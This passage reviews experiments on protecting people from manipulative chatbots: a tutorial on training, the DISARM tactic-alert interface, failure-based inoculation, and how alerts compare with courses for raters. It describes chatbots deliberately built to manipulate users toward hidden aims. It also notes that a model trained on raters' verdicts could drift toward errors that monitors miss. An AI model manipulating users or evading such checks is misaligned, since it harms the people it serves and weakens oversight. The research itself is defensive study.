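1. Participants predict the next words of a text, and their error score falls when they choose well. Some texts contain gender stereotypes or manipulative dialogue, to show how a model can learn these from its data.
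2. They imitate example answers. One example mentions New York as a former US capital, and participants score well by naming New York as the capital today.
3. They choose between two answers and earn a reward for picking the one that a reward model ranks higher. In some cases this is the more emotional or personalised answer.

The third stage shows a rater's work from the model's side, since a real reward model learns from raters' choices.

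The researchers randomly assigned 274 people in the United States to take the tutorial or watch a video about the history of AI. Each person then talked to one of three chatbots. The first asked for a donation to the charity Save the Children. The second had instructions to get money out of people by any means, for no particular cause. The third helped people book a hotel in New York while promoting certain hotels. The money was imaginary, but the researchers told participants to treat it as real.

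| What the chatbot wanted | Succeeded after the video | Succeeded after the tutorial |
|---|---|---|
| A charity donation | 75.9% | 69.2% |
| Money for itself | 32.4% | 26.2% |
| Booking a promoted hotel | 60.0% | 44.7% |
| All three combined | 59.4% | 48.2% |

Adjusted for differences between participants, the odds that a chatbot succeeded were 42% lower in the tutorial group. The 95% interval runs from 4% to 65%, so the true effect could be very small. None of the three differences was significant by itself. The overall gap of 11 points is slightly inflated because, by chance, more of the tutorial group got the chatbot whose goal was to get money for itself, which rarely succeeded in either group. With the same mix of chatbots in both groups, the gap would be about 9 points.

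#### Why understanding training might transfer

Teaching people a list of tactics prepares them mainly for those tactics. Someone who understands that training rewards answers people approve of has a reason to be careful with any polished answer, even if it uses a tactic nobody has named. The same reason applies to new models trained in a similar way.

The experiment gives this idea only limited support. The tutorial seemed to help in conversations quite different from its exercises. But no group learned a list of tactics instead, and the tutorial included examples of emotional appeals and personalisation, so the benefit may not have come from understanding how training works.

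People who took the tutorial rated their own knowledge of AI higher than the video group did, averaging 55 points out of 70 compared with 51. However, these ratings didn't explain who resisted persuasion. The tutorial group didn't rate itself significantly better than the video group at noticing or preventing AI's influence.

It's also unclear whether people became more discerning. The tutorial reduced charity donations by about as much as it reduced payments to the chatbot that requested money for itself, and Fan and colleagues acknowledge that it may have built general resistance. Among people who paid, the tutorial group gave more to charity and less to that chatbot, but only 11 people in each group paid the chatbot anything. The researchers didn't test whether the effect lasted beyond the session.

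### Exposing a chatbot's tactics

Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, tested more detailed alerts. They had 488 people in the United States ask for advice from a chatbot with a hidden, harmful aim. For example, it might steer someone who asked about managing money towards high-risk decisions. Of these people, 250 used an ordinary chat window and 238 used an interface called DISARM, which worked as follows:

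1. After the chatbot's third reply, users saw a notice that it could be manipulative, followed by a short tutorial. The notice also named the kind of pressure in the latest reply: emotional, cognitive or social.
2. From then on, a small tag under each manipulative reply named the kind of pressure.
3. Users who clicked on a reply saw the manipulative phrase highlighted, with the name of the tactic, an explanation of how it might affect them and the hidden aim it might serve.
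4. Users could also open a summary of the tactics and hidden aims in the conversation so far.

An earlier version kept a detailed panel open beside the chat. The researchers learned from interviews with 12 people that users found it overwhelming and rarely used it, so they replaced the panel with the optional summary.

People in the ordinary chat moved an average of 15.3 points out of 100 towards the belief the chatbot was promoting. Those with DISARM moved 3.3 points, or 78% less. After adjusting for topic, the difference was 12.1 points, with a 95% interval from 7.9 to 16.3.

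As in Orchinik and Rand's experiments, some of the movement may not have been persuasion. The software offered people topics on which their first ratings were low, and low ratings can rise by themselves. If 3 points of the movement came from this, DISARM removed nearly all the persuasion.

Some of DISARM's benefit may have come from its warning that the chatbot could be manipulative, rather than from the tags and explanations. Short warnings like this had already reduced persuasion in other experiments, and no group in this one got only the warning. The chatbot always had a harmful aim, so the experiment also couldn't show whether DISARM would make people reject good advice.

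DISARM had access to the tactic the chatbot planned before writing each reply, an advantage that real alert systems would usually lack. When Smith and colleagues tried to identify tactics from the text alone, two of the researchers agreed only moderately (0.35 to 0.49, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). An AI classifier's agreement with them was close to chance (0.01 to 0.11).

The software in the *AI Watchdog* experiment worked from text alone, but its task was easier because it looked for five fairly obvious behaviours that the chatbot was told to produce, whereas the DISARM chatbot could choose among 17 tactics.

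#### How people pushed back

Smith and colleagues also sorted DISARM users' 1,927 messages by kind of response. The table shows how common each kind was and how its share of a person's messages correlated with that person's movement towards the chatbot's aim.

| Response | Share of messages | Correlation with movement towards the aim |
|---|---|---|
| Going along with the chatbot | 40.5% | 0.28 |
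| Arguing with its advice | 28.4% | −0.13 |
| Redirecting it, such as by asking for alternatives | 24.0% | −0.13 |
| Expressing disbelief, discomfort or anger | 7.0% | −0.22 |
| Confronting it about manipulation | 4.6% | −0.08 (not significant) |

People who argued with the chatbot or expressed disbelief more often tended to change their beliefs less. Redirecting the chatbot was also correlated with less belief change, but this was no longer significant when the researchers used ranks instead of raw values. Confronting the chatbot was associated with smaller changes in belief overall, but not with less movement toward the view the chatbot promoted.

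These correlations are weak, and they don't show that pushing back protected anyone. People who were already hard to persuade may have argued more. A better test would randomly assign people to practise one kind of response.

Only 1.1% of the messages asked the chatbot for sources or proof, and such requests were rare even when people could see how it was trying to influence them. Raters would need to ask for sources much more often, and then check them themselves.

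### Practice with real AI failures

Komissarov (2026), in *From Diagnosis to Inoculation*, argues that people can't learn to use AI safely just by hearing that it makes mistakes, and that they need guided experience of being misled by it. In this account, AI impresses learners at first, and then one of its failures has bad consequences for them. With guidance, they learn when to accept an answer, when to check it and when to ask an expert.

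Komissarov compares telling students that AI invents facts to the supportive arguments in McGuire's experiments, which protected beliefs less well than refuted attacks did.

Komissarov presents this as a proposal, not an experimental result. The supporting examples come from a programming course with 57 students. One student let an AI design an entire program, which then produced wrong results during a live demonstration. The student found this "humiliating" and later designed program structure without AI and wrote tests for the code. Another student received lavish praise from an AI for a statistical analysis with a basic flaw, which a classmate noticed immediately. That student started asking the AI what was wrong with an approach before asking whether it was good.

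These stories are plausible, but the course had no comparison group and didn't measure students' judgement before and after. Komissarov also acknowledges a possible bias towards noticing cases that fitted the theory.

Evidence from other tasks is mixed. Czech readers got better at recognising AI writing when they learned of their mistakes immediately. Practice phishing emails at UC San Diego Health also showed people that they had been fooled, but had little effect. Komissarov could reply that clicking on a practice email has no real consequences, unlike failing in front of a class.

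Komissarov suggests testing the proposal by randomly assigning people to experience AI failures, receive instruction alone or receive neither. Researchers would measure how people use AI after a delay, and whether they can handle types of failure they haven't practised on. For raters, the failures could be gold items that they wrongly approve, followed by an explanation.

### A lasting skill or a working alert

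Raters who have learned to check answers don't need special software to do it, and they can sometimes find errors that no software would detect, but they have to keep up the skill. Alerts don't rely on raters' memory, but they help only when the software is running and correct.

Alerts may also teach people little. In the month-long study by Rani and colleagues, a chatbot's corrections didn't improve people's unaided judgement of news. Neither the *AI Watchdog* experiment nor the DISARM one tested people after the alerts stopped.

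Whether alerts work better than a course depends on how many of the wrong answers the software detects. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that untrained raters approve 50% of wrong answers and a course reduces this to 40%. Another group gets alerts instead. These raters approve 25% of the wrong answers that trigger an alert but 55% of those that don't, because they take the absence of an alert as a sign that the answer is correct.

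| Share of wrong answers that trigger an alert | Miss rate with alerts | Miss rate after the course |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 31% | 40% |
| 50% | 40% | 40% |
| 20% | 49% | 40% |

Alerts work better than the course only if they detect more than half of the wrong answers. Like a course, they could lose their value once the developer trains a model on the raters' verdicts, because the model could shift towards errors that don't trigger alerts.

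False alerts are a separate problem. Poonsiriwong and colleagues chose their detection software because it agreed with the script on 92% of replies in a trial, but agreement fell to about 80% during the experiment. People in the group with dismissable alerts got about 13 each, including about four for replies with no scripted manipulation. Human checkers found manipulation in only 2% of such replies, so most of those four alerts were probably false.

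The share of false alerts would be much higher if errors were rarer than in the experiment, where about a third of the chatbot's replies were manipulative. Suppose software with the same accuracy monitored 1,000 answers, of which 50 were wrong. It would flag about 44 of the wrong answers but also about 215 of the correct ones, so five out of six alerts would be false. Raters might learn to ignore the alerts, or trust them and reject many correct answers. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Gupta and colleagues in which a wearable fact-checker helped people tell true information from false, but could steer them away from accurate information when it made a mistake.

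Poonsiriwong and colleagues suggest combining lessons with simple alerts, but they didn't test this. An employer could test it on gold items by randomly turning alerts off for some raters and comparing their d′ with the other raters' d′. The gold set should also include wrong answers that don't trigger an alert and correct answers that do. Raters who approve the wrong answers and reject the correct ones are relying on the alerts instead of checking the answers.
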